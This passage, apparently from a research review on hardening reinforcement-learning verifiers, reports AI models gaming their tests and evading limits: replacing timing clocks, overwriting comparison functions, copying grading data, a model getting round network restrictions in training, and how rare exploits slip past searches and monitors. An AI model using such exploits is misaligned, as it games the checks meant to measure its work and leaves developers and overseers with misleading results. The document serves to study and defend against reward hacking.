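| All three gates | 91.2% |
| No replay | 87.6% |
| No fresh attempt | 91.5% |
| No patch review | 93.5% |
| No gates | 71.2% |

Removing all three gates lowered the acceptance rate for honest solutions by 20 points, but removing any one lowered it by at most 3.6. The gates therefore seem to overlap, so that when one is missing, the other two still catch most of the patches that would reject honest solutions. Without any gates, most of the drop came early, and the rate was down to 74.8% after two rounds. Removing them all reduced the success rate of verifier-aware attacks only slightly, from 63.1% to 57.5%. Patch review probably does more to keep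 fixers from weakening checks than to protect honest solutions, which would explain why the acceptance rate for honest solutions was slightly higher without it.

With all three gates, honest solve rates on Terminal-Bench and KernelBench stayed within about two points of their original values, but they fell further on SETA.

| Agent | Terminal-Bench | KernelBench | SETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 95.6% → 96.9% | 94.2% → 90.3% |
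| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 98.7% → 98.1% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 92.5% → 90.6% | 92.5% → 84.5% |

SETA's automatically generated tasks cover many kinds of software, so they probably resemble a large training set more closely than the other two benchmarks do. The average loss on SETA was four to eight points, which suggests that the Terminal-Bench result may not hold everywhere.

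The comparison with the 11-point loss in the first study is also imperfect, because the two studies used different models and tasks. Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that their weaker model could solve, and the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks also had known honest solutions to replay. Developers often want to train on tasks that current models rarely solve. Those tasks may have no honest solution to replay, and a failed fresh attempt is weak evidence that the patch rejects honest solutions.

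On KernelBench, the team also had the agents read notes from other tasks instead of importing code from a pool. Each note describes an exploit, the repair and any known harm to honest solutions, and the system adds whether the repair passed the gates. Notes on rejected repairs help other fixers avoid them. A reused repair must still pass all the gates on the new task, which should prevent a repeat of the `load_inline` mistake.

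### Running the exploit again

None of the three gates reruns the exploit after the repair, so a failed patch is caught only if the hacker exposes it in the next round.

Rajan found that repairs often fail in this way. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests to block known exploits on SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a language model judged whether each test would do so. In the one run that used the right exploits and had no other check, the judge counted seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran the tests on the exploits and the reference fixes, and only one of the seven repairs rejected the exploit and accepted the reference fix.

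Many of the new tests were wrong. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of what the function's documentation describes. Discarding the tests that reject the reference removes those errors but leaves tests that don't block exploits. Rajan could check 42 of the remaining tests that the judge had predicted would block an exploit, and 16 of them let the exploit pass.

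The sample was small and the model is now old, but running each new test once on the reference and once on the exploit is simple enough to be worth doing anyway. Rajan later applied both checks to 324 wrong patches in a coding model's training data and obtained a working test for 290 of them. This method still needs honest solutions other than the reference, because the verifier that blocked `load_inline` would have passed both checks.

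### One repair at a time, or all at once?

A developer could collect many exploits and repair them together, which would need fewer rounds of validation but can miss problems, as Zeng and colleagues' record of one task shows. The agent has to fix a bug that makes Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, miscalculate whether the parts of a combined model are independent. The verifier already ran in a separate container, but it received the agent's whole working directory.

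| What the hacker did | How the fixer responded |
|---|---|
| Submitted its own test files in place of the real ones | Copied only the file that needed fixing, and added tests that belong to the verifier |
| Replaced the comparison function in NumPy, a maths library, with one that does nothing | Wrote a separate comparison function |
| Had its code trace which function was calling it and overwrite the new comparison | Wrote the comparisons directly into the tests |
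| Made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early | Checked the answers independently and required every test to finish |

The third attack targeted a function that the second repair had added, so no collection of attacks on the original verifier could have included it. The researchers also used a batch of attacks on this task to make a single repair. It added tests that the submission couldn't replace, but those tests still used NumPy's comparison function. Opus 5, reading the code, cheated successfully in all three attempts against the batch repair and in none of three against the loop's final version.

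For the comparison across all 102 tasks, the batch method collected up to 15 successful attacks per task from at most 45 tries, then made one repair. The rates are per-attempt rates for Opus 5.

| Method | Honest solve rate | Verifier-aware attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| One batch repair, with gates | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| One batch repair, no gates | 83.0% | 72.5% |
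| Loop, after 2 rounds | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Loop, after 15 rounds | 91.2% | 63.1% |

Zeng and colleagues compare their loop's final attack success rate of 63.1% with the 72.5% for batch repair without gates. That understates the loop's advantage, because the ungated repair also rejected many more honest solutions. Batch repair with gates is the fairer comparison, and its attack success rate was 20 points higher than the loop's.

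The researchers acknowledge that the full loop used more compute than the batch method, but this can't explain the whole difference. Two rounds of the loop allow at most six attack attempts per task, far fewer than 45, yet they gave a lower attack success rate than the gated batch repair. Seeing how the hacker responds to a repair appears to help more than a longer list of attacks on the original.

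Repairs can also increase the computing resources a verifier needs. In a KernelBench task that averages a large block of numbers, a hacker calculated the right answer once and returned the stored copy in every timed run. The fixer gave each run new input, which takes up about 8 GiB of memory, so the verifier now has to create and delete these inputs one set at a time.

### General hardening measures

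A developer can apply some defences without first finding an exploit in each task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested four such defences on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs. The 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, received ordinary instructions that did not mention cheating, so the results show how often the models cheated without being told to, whereas the loops above measure how often an agent succeeds at cheating when told to. The models were not trained on these tasks.

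| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| A check on each step of the work | 4.4% |
| Less access to files near the task | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict formats and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each measure removed the same share of exploits regardless of the others, all four together would have left about 1.3%. The actual figure was lower, so the measures seem to cover different exploits. The rate of correct solutions barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. A grader checked correctness by recalculating the answers on hidden data.

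In one task, the agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which normally takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data next to the log and copied the answers in two steps. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the task honestly. This kind of repair can't cause an honest solution to be rejected, because no honest solution needs the folder.

Part of the improvement follows from how the benchmark counts exploits. Fixed rules scan the record of each run for known signs of cheating, such as reading the grading folder. Once that folder is removed, agents can't read it, so the count for that exploit must fall, but the rules might miss a new kind of exploit. A manual review of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but 50 runs is a small sample when cheating is this rare.

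A repair that makes honest work much harder may also increase cheating through the remaining exploits, even if it rejects no correct solution. Thaman's harder versions of the tasks had more data, stricter formats and tighter time limits, but the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs needed a median of 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%.

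### Tasks that no patch can save

Some tasks ask for something that the verifier cannot observe. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to destroy files with `shred`, a program that overwrites data several times so that nobody can recover it. Zhong and colleagues point out that inside the container, shredded files and ordinarily deleted files look the same, because both are gone. The container has no access to the underlying disk, so no test run there can distinguish the two methods.

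A check that searches the command history for the word "shred" would pass an agent that shredded an unrelated file and reject an honest agent that wrote its own program to overwrite the data.

A developer could redesign the task around a virtual disk whose raw contents the verifier can read. The verifier could then detect ordinary deletion, but the disk would show only the last overwrite, so counting the passes would also require a log of every write. It may be simpler to change the instructions to ask only that the data be unrecoverable from the virtual disk. A person would have to make that change, because neither loop's fixer is allowed to rewrite the instructions.

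Other tasks need an expert's decision before anyone can repair them. One of the scientific graders that Rajan tested accepted a reconstructed map even after every value had been multiplied by 1.34. Some legitimate methods underestimate these values, so a stricter limit might reject their results. Rajan repaired the other four faulty graders but left this one until someone decides how large an error is acceptable.

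Discarding a task is the simplest option, and a training set with thousands of environments can usually spare one. But tasks like secure deletion, where the method matters and leaves little trace, would disappear first, and the policy would get no practice at them. Redesigning a task is easier to justify when few other tasks cover the same skill.

It is also hard to know when to give up on a task. After Zeng and colleagues' loop, Opus 5 could still cheat without hints on 94 of the 295 tasks it had exploited before. Some of these may be beyond repair, while others may only need more rounds. A developer who can't tell which are which can leave them all out of the next training run and add back any that are fixed later.

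## How much of what a later policy would exploit can be caught in advance?

Hardening an environment could block known exploits, stop a stronger model from finding new ones, or reduce the cheating that a policy learns in training. Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues tested their repaired environments against known exploits and stronger models, but Zeng and colleagues leave training a policy in the repaired environments to future work. The evidence on whether hardening reduces learned cheating comes from other studies, most of which used small models and simple tasks.

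### Attacks before and after hardening

In both studies, a weaker model hardened the environments and stronger held-out attackers tested them. Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for hardening. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, except on KernelBench, where they used GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives attack success rates per attempt, before and after hardening.

| Study and benchmark | Attacker | Hinted | Blind, no hints | Verifier-aware |
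|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% | – |
| June, KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 61% → 0% | – |
| June, Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% | – |
| October, Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 95.4% → 5.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| October, Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.2% → 2.3% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| October, Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 1.0% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |
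| October, KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 67.9% → 0% | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |
| October, SETA | Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% → 15.9% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |

On KernelBench, both studies reduced the success rate of blind attacks to zero or close to it. The June result comes from one task, although all the Level 1 tasks share its verifier. That verifier rejected legitimate kernels until the researchers relaxed it. The October study tested 53 tasks. Most of its improvement came from moving the verifier and its timing out of the submission's reach, which cut Opus 5's blind success rate from 93.1% to 3.1% before the loop had made any repairs.

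The two studies differ most on known exploits in Terminal-Bench. In June, when the tests still ran in the agent's container, hardening reduced hinted attacks only from 50% to 39%. In October, separating the tests from that container was enough to cut Opus 5's rate from 95.4% to 18.3%, and the repairs brought it down to 5.2%. After separation, all three attackers did worse on Terminal-Bench with hints than without them, probably because the hints led them to spend attempts on exploits that no longer worked. The low figures therefore don't mean that knowing about exploits no longer helps an attacker.

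Counting tasks instead of attempts gives a better idea of how much the weaker model missed. Opus 5, a stronger model, made three blind attempts at each task. The number of tasks on which it cheated at least once fell after hardening from 52 to 0 of the 53 KernelBench tasks, from 89 to 18 of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and from 154 to 78 of the 155 SETA tasks. SETA, where it still cheated on about half the tasks, most resembles a large training set.

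More rounds of the same loop would probably not close this gap. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's blind success rate was 30.1% after separation, 13.1% after five rounds of attack and repair, and 12.1% after fifteen. Over the last ten rounds, its verifier-aware rate fell from 72.9% to 63.1%. So the later repairs mostly blocked exploits that an attacker finds by reading the code, and blocked few of those that Opus 5 was still finding without reading it.

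### What remains for an attacker that reads the code

The 63.1% rate shows that many exploits remain in the hardened Terminal-Bench environments, even though blind attackers seldom find them. Separation stops an agent from tampering with the tests, but if a test only looks for the right words in a file, the agent can still put them there. After separation alone, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifier-aware success rate was 89.9%, slightly higher than before.

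A blind attack models training more closely, because a policy normally can't see the verifier's code. Zhong and colleagues kept their held-out attackers blind for that reason. But if the environment shows the policy its tests, as some programming tasks do, the verifier-aware rate is more relevant.

Even a blind attacker is more likely than a policy to look for exploits, because the researchers tell it to cheat. But the policy makes far more attempts, and training reinforces whatever earned reward, so the policy can gradually learn about a verifier whose code it never sees. Over a long training run, it might find some of the faults that only verifier-aware attackers found in three attempts.

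Letting the hardening model read the verifier helped against all three kinds of attack. The table gives Opus 5's success rates per attempt on Terminal-Bench.

| Hardening | Blind | Hinted | Verifier-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separation and a blind search | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
| Separation and a verifier-aware search | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The blind search improved little on separation alone, probably because a weak model that can't read the code soon stops finding new exploits. When Luna could read the code, it found faults that a stronger attacker would otherwise have exploited even without seeing the code. Developers who use a weaker model to harden a verifier should therefore almost certainly give it the verifier's code.

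### Training on leaky and repaired tests

Attack rates show what an agent can do when someone asks it to cheat. Finding out what a policy would learn requires training one copy in the original environment and another in the repaired version, then grading both with a stricter verifier than either had in training. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey runs to September 2026, found no studies of how verifier errors affect training in agent environments. Anthropic trained Hacker-Opus in hackable production environments but reported no matching run in repaired ones.

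Researchers have made this comparison with simpler verifiers. Li and colleagues' small policy learned to exploit their original judge on a large scale, but their hardened judge prevented this. Gupta and Joshi report that a fresh automated search could still find strings that fooled the hardened judges at rates of 8.75% to 31%. The policy did not find these strings, so in this case the search overestimated what training would exploit.

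Zhang compared training on weak and stronger test suites for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In each of five pairs, one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained with the original tests and the other with the extra MBPP+ tests. Both copies trained for 400 steps with the same 250 tasks, random seeds and computing budget. Before training, Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and set 1.5 percentage points as the size of an important difference.

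Adding extra tests made the training reward more accurate but hardly improved the model. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the extended set. On 292 tasks that neither copy of the model had trained on, the copy trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.75 points.

Zhang's check of the untrained model's solutions predicted well which tasks would reward suspect programs during training, meaning programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. About half of these programs turned out to be wrong. On the 77 tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts during training were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its share of suspect rewards during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

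These rates and the overall share of about 15% imply that roughly 90% of the suspect rewards came from flagged tasks. The check did much worse by number of tasks. It missed 74 tasks on which training produced suspect passes, almost as many as it found, but those tasks produced few of the suspect rewards. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the suspect rewards.

The check worked because almost nothing new appeared during training. Suspect programs received 14.5% of rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. In 800-step runs with those models, the share of rewards going to suspect programs showed no growth either, although the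 test was too weak to rule out a modest rise in one of them.

Because the tests only pass or fail a program, a suspect program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. If a group of attempts contains both, training would not favour the suspect one over the correct one. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing attempt was suspect, so training would favour only suspect programs. But in the KernelBench example at the start, replacing the clock earned more reward than any honest kernel in the group, so training would favour it even when honest kernels were available.

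The result is therefore reassuring about honest mistakes that pass weak tests, but it provides little evidence about deliberate exploits. It also applies only to small models, short exercises and fairly short training runs.

### Random and repeated errors

Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter, largely because they have studied different kinds of error. If a verifier errs at random, independently of what the policy wrote, its effect on training depends mainly on this quantity:

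J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Correct answers earn reward 90% of the time and wrong ones 20%. The difference, 0.7, is J. The policy should still learn to answer correctly, but more slowly than with a verifier that makes no errors. If J were zero, the reward would carry no information about correctness, and if J were negative, wrong answers would earn reward more often than correct ones.

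Training can succeed despite a lot of random error in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were accurate. In the same study, however, reversing only 30% of the rewards made a Llama model's training collapse, so J doesn't fully determine the outcome.

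A real verifier that mistakenly accepts a string or trick once will usually accept it again, so a policy can learn to use it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of both kinds in a verifier for sums with decimals, then trained two open models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters against it.

Moderate random errors and a repeated false negative only slowed learning. When one verifier rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums.

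Repeated false positives did more harm. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, and the policy stopped improving because almost every answer earned reward. Another verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it to the start of a mostly sound calculation and levelled off below its normal performance. When the word was "python", the policy wrote something resembling a program and made up the program's output. Gupta and Joshi report that its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier.

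Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They grade each attempt with a perfect verifier and compare its reward with the group's average, as in training. They then average this comparison over the attempts that contain the trigger, the feature the faulty verifier rewards. If two of four attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger's conditional advantage is then +1 if it appears only in the correct attempts and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones.

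The outcome also depends on how often the untrained model produces the trigger. Common triggers that accompanied bad answers caused collapse, while common triggers that accompanied good answers usually caused training to level off. Rare triggers mattered less. Those that accompanied bad answers tended to disappear, though the policy could still learn those that accompanied good answers along with the correct method.

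A developer who knows of an exploit could estimate both quantities before training by sampling the untrained policy and grading the samples with a more reliable verifier. The estimates would help the developer decide which exploits to fix first, but they can't help with exploits nobody has identified. They may also be unreliable if the verifier has several faults that interact, a case these experiments did not test.

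A partial repair can also make training worse. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the correct value. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. This was probably because the reward pushed their answers consistently too high or too low. Halving a verifier's false-positive rate therefore may not halve the bad behaviour a policy learns.

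### Predicting damage from the verifier alone

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tried to predict the damage without sampling from a policy in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). In their task, a set of access rules allows or blocks an action, and a model must name the features of the situation that determined the decision. There are ten features and 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a computer to work out every smallest set of features that would settle each decision. The researchers could therefore calculate an exact reward for every explanation and compare it with the reward from a faulty verifier.

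They first gave each verifier prepared explanations of known quality. Some were correct, while others left out reasons or added irrelevant ones. *Selection error* is how often the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. They also recorded whether the verifier was optimistic, scoring explanations too high on average, or pessimistic, scoring them too low.

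They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on new sets of rules. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier rewarded | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The decision alone, ignoring the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
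| Features that are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Required features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The exact reward, misreading 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| The exact reward, misreading 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The exact reward, misreading 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| The exact reward, unable to distinguish some features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

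The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained against the verifier that checked only whether the listed features were enough, because that verifier could not penalise extra features. Late in training, one explanation listed eight features when only three mattered. In one run, the verifier scored the policy's explanations at 0.940 while their true score was 0.667. The prepared explanations had included padded ones, so the developer could have seen this fault before training.

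Selection error alone doesn't rank the damage correctly. The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest error but did less harm than the one that rewarded padding. Almost every attempt soon earned full reward from it, so in 137 of the 150 steps the attempts did not differ in reward and the policy learned nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues allow for this in a formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

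The formula predicts damage, the fall in true score compared with training on the exact reward, as β × s × u. The selection error s comes from a second test, on situations like those in training, and u is the share of steps in which attempts earned different rewards. The multiplier β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.6, the predicted damage is 0.22 for an optimistic verifier and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. A developer needs a short trial run to estimate u, so the prediction still requires some training.

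The researchers fitted the formula after the first set of runs had finished, so its good fit to those runs is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. In a second implementation, optimistic verifiers again did more harm for the same selection error, but the multipliers fell to 0.565 and 0.175. With these multipliers, the losses in the example above would be 0.07 and 0.02. The verifier that rewarded padding lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and by a clear margin in seven, but every loss was less than half the original one. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, such as numerical precision, and none accounted for it.

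A similar test also predicted the result of training with a language model judge better than intuition did. At the start of training, the judge scored the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, so the researchers expected the policy to exploit it. But the judge mostly ranked good explanations above bad ones in the prepared set, and training with it produced a true score of 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. One run is not much evidence, but the result fits the way training compares attempts within a group. A verifier that scores every attempt too high does little harm if it still ranks them correctly.

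How much a policy exploits a fault also depends on its skill. One model started at 0.672 and lost only 0.017 with the verifier that rewarded padding, too little to distinguish from chance. After more preparatory training, it started at 0.764 and lost 0.087 with the same verifier. Testing the verifier alone can't show that a more capable policy will exploit a fault that a weaker one barely exploited.

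### Exploits that training never reaches

Some exploits that a search finds would never have affected the policy. Anthropic says the environments it used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7 contained exploits that the model did not discover during training. In later experiments with production coding environments, its researchers instead told models about exploits through synthetic documents or the prompt.

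Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges and trained policies against them. The policies learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never found the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. In *Countdown-Code*, where a policy could alter its own tests, only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

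What a model has seen before reinforcement learning can change this. *Countdown-Code* also trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. An exploit that one policy never tried may therefore become common in a later policy that was first trained on data containing cheating. Repairing the exploit may help later runs even if the current run doesn't need it.

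### Exploits that a search misses

The opposite error, missing a real exploit, is more serious because it leaves the developer confident in a faulty environment. The developers' tests missed the exploits of the policies that learned to send their judges a lone bracket or pages of template code. Gupta and Joshi report a similar case with a model that scores the individual steps of a solution. The model had resisted an automated attack that used its internal calculations, but a policy trained against it learned to exploit it.

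A stronger policy may also give a verifier harder answers to judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers rejected by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, and a verifier that has the correct answer may be less affected. Gupta and Joshi therefore hypothesize, rather than conclude, that tests on a fixed set of outputs understate what a policy will exploit.

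A short trial run can also mislead. In one experiment, a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to do so failed and it returned to honest work, but it later tried again and succeeded. A developer who stopped the trial after the early failures would have missed the later cheating. Such cheating emerged most readily when honest attempts seldom earned reward. One small model ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of problems.

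### Being able to cheat and choosing to

Agents in the hardening studies were asked to cheat, so those studies measure ability. Thaman gave models ordinary instructions, which comes closer to measuring inclination. Across the 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though these models may have been able to cheat in the remaining runs too. The rate can be much higher on other tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on the RE-Bench benchmark.

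These rates can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 69.9% on Terminal-Bench because the models and tasks differ. EleutherAI's experiment allows a fairer comparison. Its two fine-tuned models found exploits about equally often when asked, but one used them far more than the other when not asked. They would have begun training with very different chances of earning reward by cheating, despite having almost the same ability to find exploits.

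A policy's inclination to cheat can also change during training. A policy that tries an exploit once in a thousand attempts would appear not to cheat in a small test, but a full training run would give it many chances to be rewarded for the exploit. So a low rate of unprompted cheating before training is a poor reason to leave a known exploit in place.

Sampling the untrained policy with its normal instructions, as Zhang did, shows which faults will earn reward from the first step of training, so those are the most urgent to repair. Asking a stronger agent to cheat finds faults that the policy may exploit later, or that only its successor will exploit. If there isn't time to repair every fault, developers can add a check for each remaining exploit and watch during training for the first attempt that earns reward from it.

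## What does a search that finds nothing show?

When an agent tries to cheat in an environment and fails every time, either the environment has no exploit or the agent missed it. How likely a miss is depends on how often the exploit turns up. If each attempt finds it with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that all n attempts miss = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an exploit turns up in 0.1% of attempts, a search of 50 attempts will miss it 95% of the time. At the same rate, a training run with 100,000 attempts would hit the exploit about 100 times, and every hit would earn reward.

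A tester can also use the formula in reverse, to find the largest p at which n failures in a row would happen at least 5% of the time. This 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 attempts, it is close to 3/n.

| Failed attempts | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of missing an exploit with p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 99.7% |
| 49 | 5.9% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
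| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | almost zero |

The second row applies to the 49 blind KernelBench attempts, none of which slowed down the reference program. That result is compatible with agents using this exploit in one of every 20 attempts. The rate could also rise after the verifier is hardened, because the original offered easier ways to cheat, such as replacing the clock, which left agents little reason to look for others.

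### Three failed attempts

Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks before hardening, and that its blind attacks all failed on 201 of these afterwards. Opus 5 made only three attempts per task, so for any one of the 201, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate per attempt is 63%. If it could exploit a task in one attempt out of five, all three attempts would fail 51% of the time.

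Pooling the attempts doesn't solve the problem. A run of 603 failures would normally put an upper bound of 0.5% on the success rate, but these tasks are in the group only because their attempts failed. On KernelBench, Opus 5 failed in all 159 blind attempts at the 53 hardened tasks. Nobody picked those tasks by their results, so 1.9% is a fair upper bound on its average success rate, although the rate on a single task could be much higher.

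The hardening loop also stops and labels a task "robust" after three failures, if it has already accepted a repair and no earlier attack earned the reward on the current version. Suppose the repairs achieve nothing, and the hacker still has a 30% chance of success on each attempt. All three attempts would then fail in 34% of rounds, and the loop would stop within five rounds 88% of the time.

Two of the tasks with this label turned out differently. One, from SETA, was to fix a program that starts and stops other processes. The loop made four repairs, and then three attacks failed. Opus 5 had cheated in all three attempts at the original task while reading the verifier's code, but it failed in all three attempts at the repaired version.

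The other was the KernelBench task of averaging a large block of numbers, where the loop stopped in the same way after five repairs. Opus 5 then found another exploit. Its submission did the calculation on the computer's main processor and gave the GPU only tiny operations. The verifier timed only the GPU's work, so it reported an inflated speed-up.

### An exploit in one episode out of 10,000

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its safety tests, reports how often a rare exploit occurred in a real training run. The model got around the network restrictions in its training environment and downloaded data from the internet that let it skip the task. Another Claude model summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from across the run and rated how concerning each one was. Attempts appeared in about 0.05% of training episodes, and successes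 in about 0.01%.

At a success rate of 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one successful bypass. About 6,000 would give the same chance of seeing the bypass tried, successfully or not, so testers should examine failed tries too. If the reviewing model recognised only half of the successes, the tester would need about 60,000 attempts to see one. A tester who knew which environments made the bypass possible might need fewer, but Anthropic says the bypass was rare even where it could have worked and helped.

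Asking for the exploit was far more efficient. In a separate audit, an investigator model asked Mythos Preview to find such a bypass, and Mythos Preview used the same technique. This is a good reason to tell searchers to cheat instead of only watching what they do under normal instructions. But someone has to think to ask for that kind of exploit.

Anthropic also tested an early version of the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. This test missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic says the test missed them because they were rare, the automated auditor had difficulty simulating very long tasks, and the short window encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. More attempts of the same kind would have helped to find rare behaviours, but would not have helped the auditor simulate long tasks.

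### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula applies only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeated attempts by one model don't meet this condition, because the model may be unable to find a particular exploit however many times it tries.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is able to find an exploit, and that a model with this ability succeeds in 10% of attempts. After 49 attempts, a model that is able to find the exploit has almost certainly done so. The overall chance of missing it is still just over 50%, and more attempts with the same model cannot reduce that chance below 50%. Adding a second model could reduce it to about 25% if the exploits that model misses are unrelated to those the first one misses, but a second model from the same family might hardly reduce it at all.

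In one version of the loop that Zhong and colleagues ran on KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash attacked without seeing the verifier's code and without repairs from other tasks. It stopped finding exploits after two rounds, so the task counted as robust. They then tested the repaired verifier with attacks that two stronger models had written for the original one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 20% of the time. Those from Claude Opus 4.7, which had not seen the repairs, succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as against the original verifier.

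Zhong and colleagues argue that shared blind spots matter less if the searcher and the policy come from the same generation of models, because the policy would then be unlikely to find what the searcher missed. This argument is reasonable at the start of training, when the two models still resemble each other. It is less convincing later, because the reward can push the policy towards outputs that neither model would have produced at first, such as the pages of template code in Gaia2.

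Attempts also stop being independent when an agent remembers earlier ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a row. They could remember previous games, and the answer was in a hidden file. The models that cheated often played several games before they first opened the file, but afterwards they almost always opened it again. A test of single games would have missed much of this cheating.

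Training has a stronger effect because it changes the policy itself. The estimate of 100 hits in 100,000 attempts assumes that p stays at 0.1%. If p doubled after every 10,000 attempts, the same run would contain more than 10,000 hits. The rate can also fall, for example if honest attempts earn more reward. A tester who samples only the untrained policy cannot tell whether the rate will rise or fall.

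### How far sampling can reach

A standard measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after the change. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural ones. The measure can also describe a search that makes n attempts and keeps the one with the highest reward, known as best-of-n sampling. If no two attempts tie, the divergence from ordinary sampling is:

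divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from giving each output a rank u, the share of ordinary outputs that score lower. Ordinary outputs are spread evenly over ranks from 0 to 1, while the best of n has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the best outputs, which equals ln n + (n − 1) × the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With pass-or-fail rewards, many outputs tie, and the formula gives only an upper limit.

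The divergence grows very slowly. It is 2.9 nats for 50 attempts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.5 for 100,000.

Training can produce a much larger divergence. If a policy originally used an exploit with probability p, and training makes it use the exploit every time without changing anything else, the divergence is ln(1/p). When p is one in a million, that is 13.8 nats, and best-of-n sampling would need about 2.7 million attempts to reach it.

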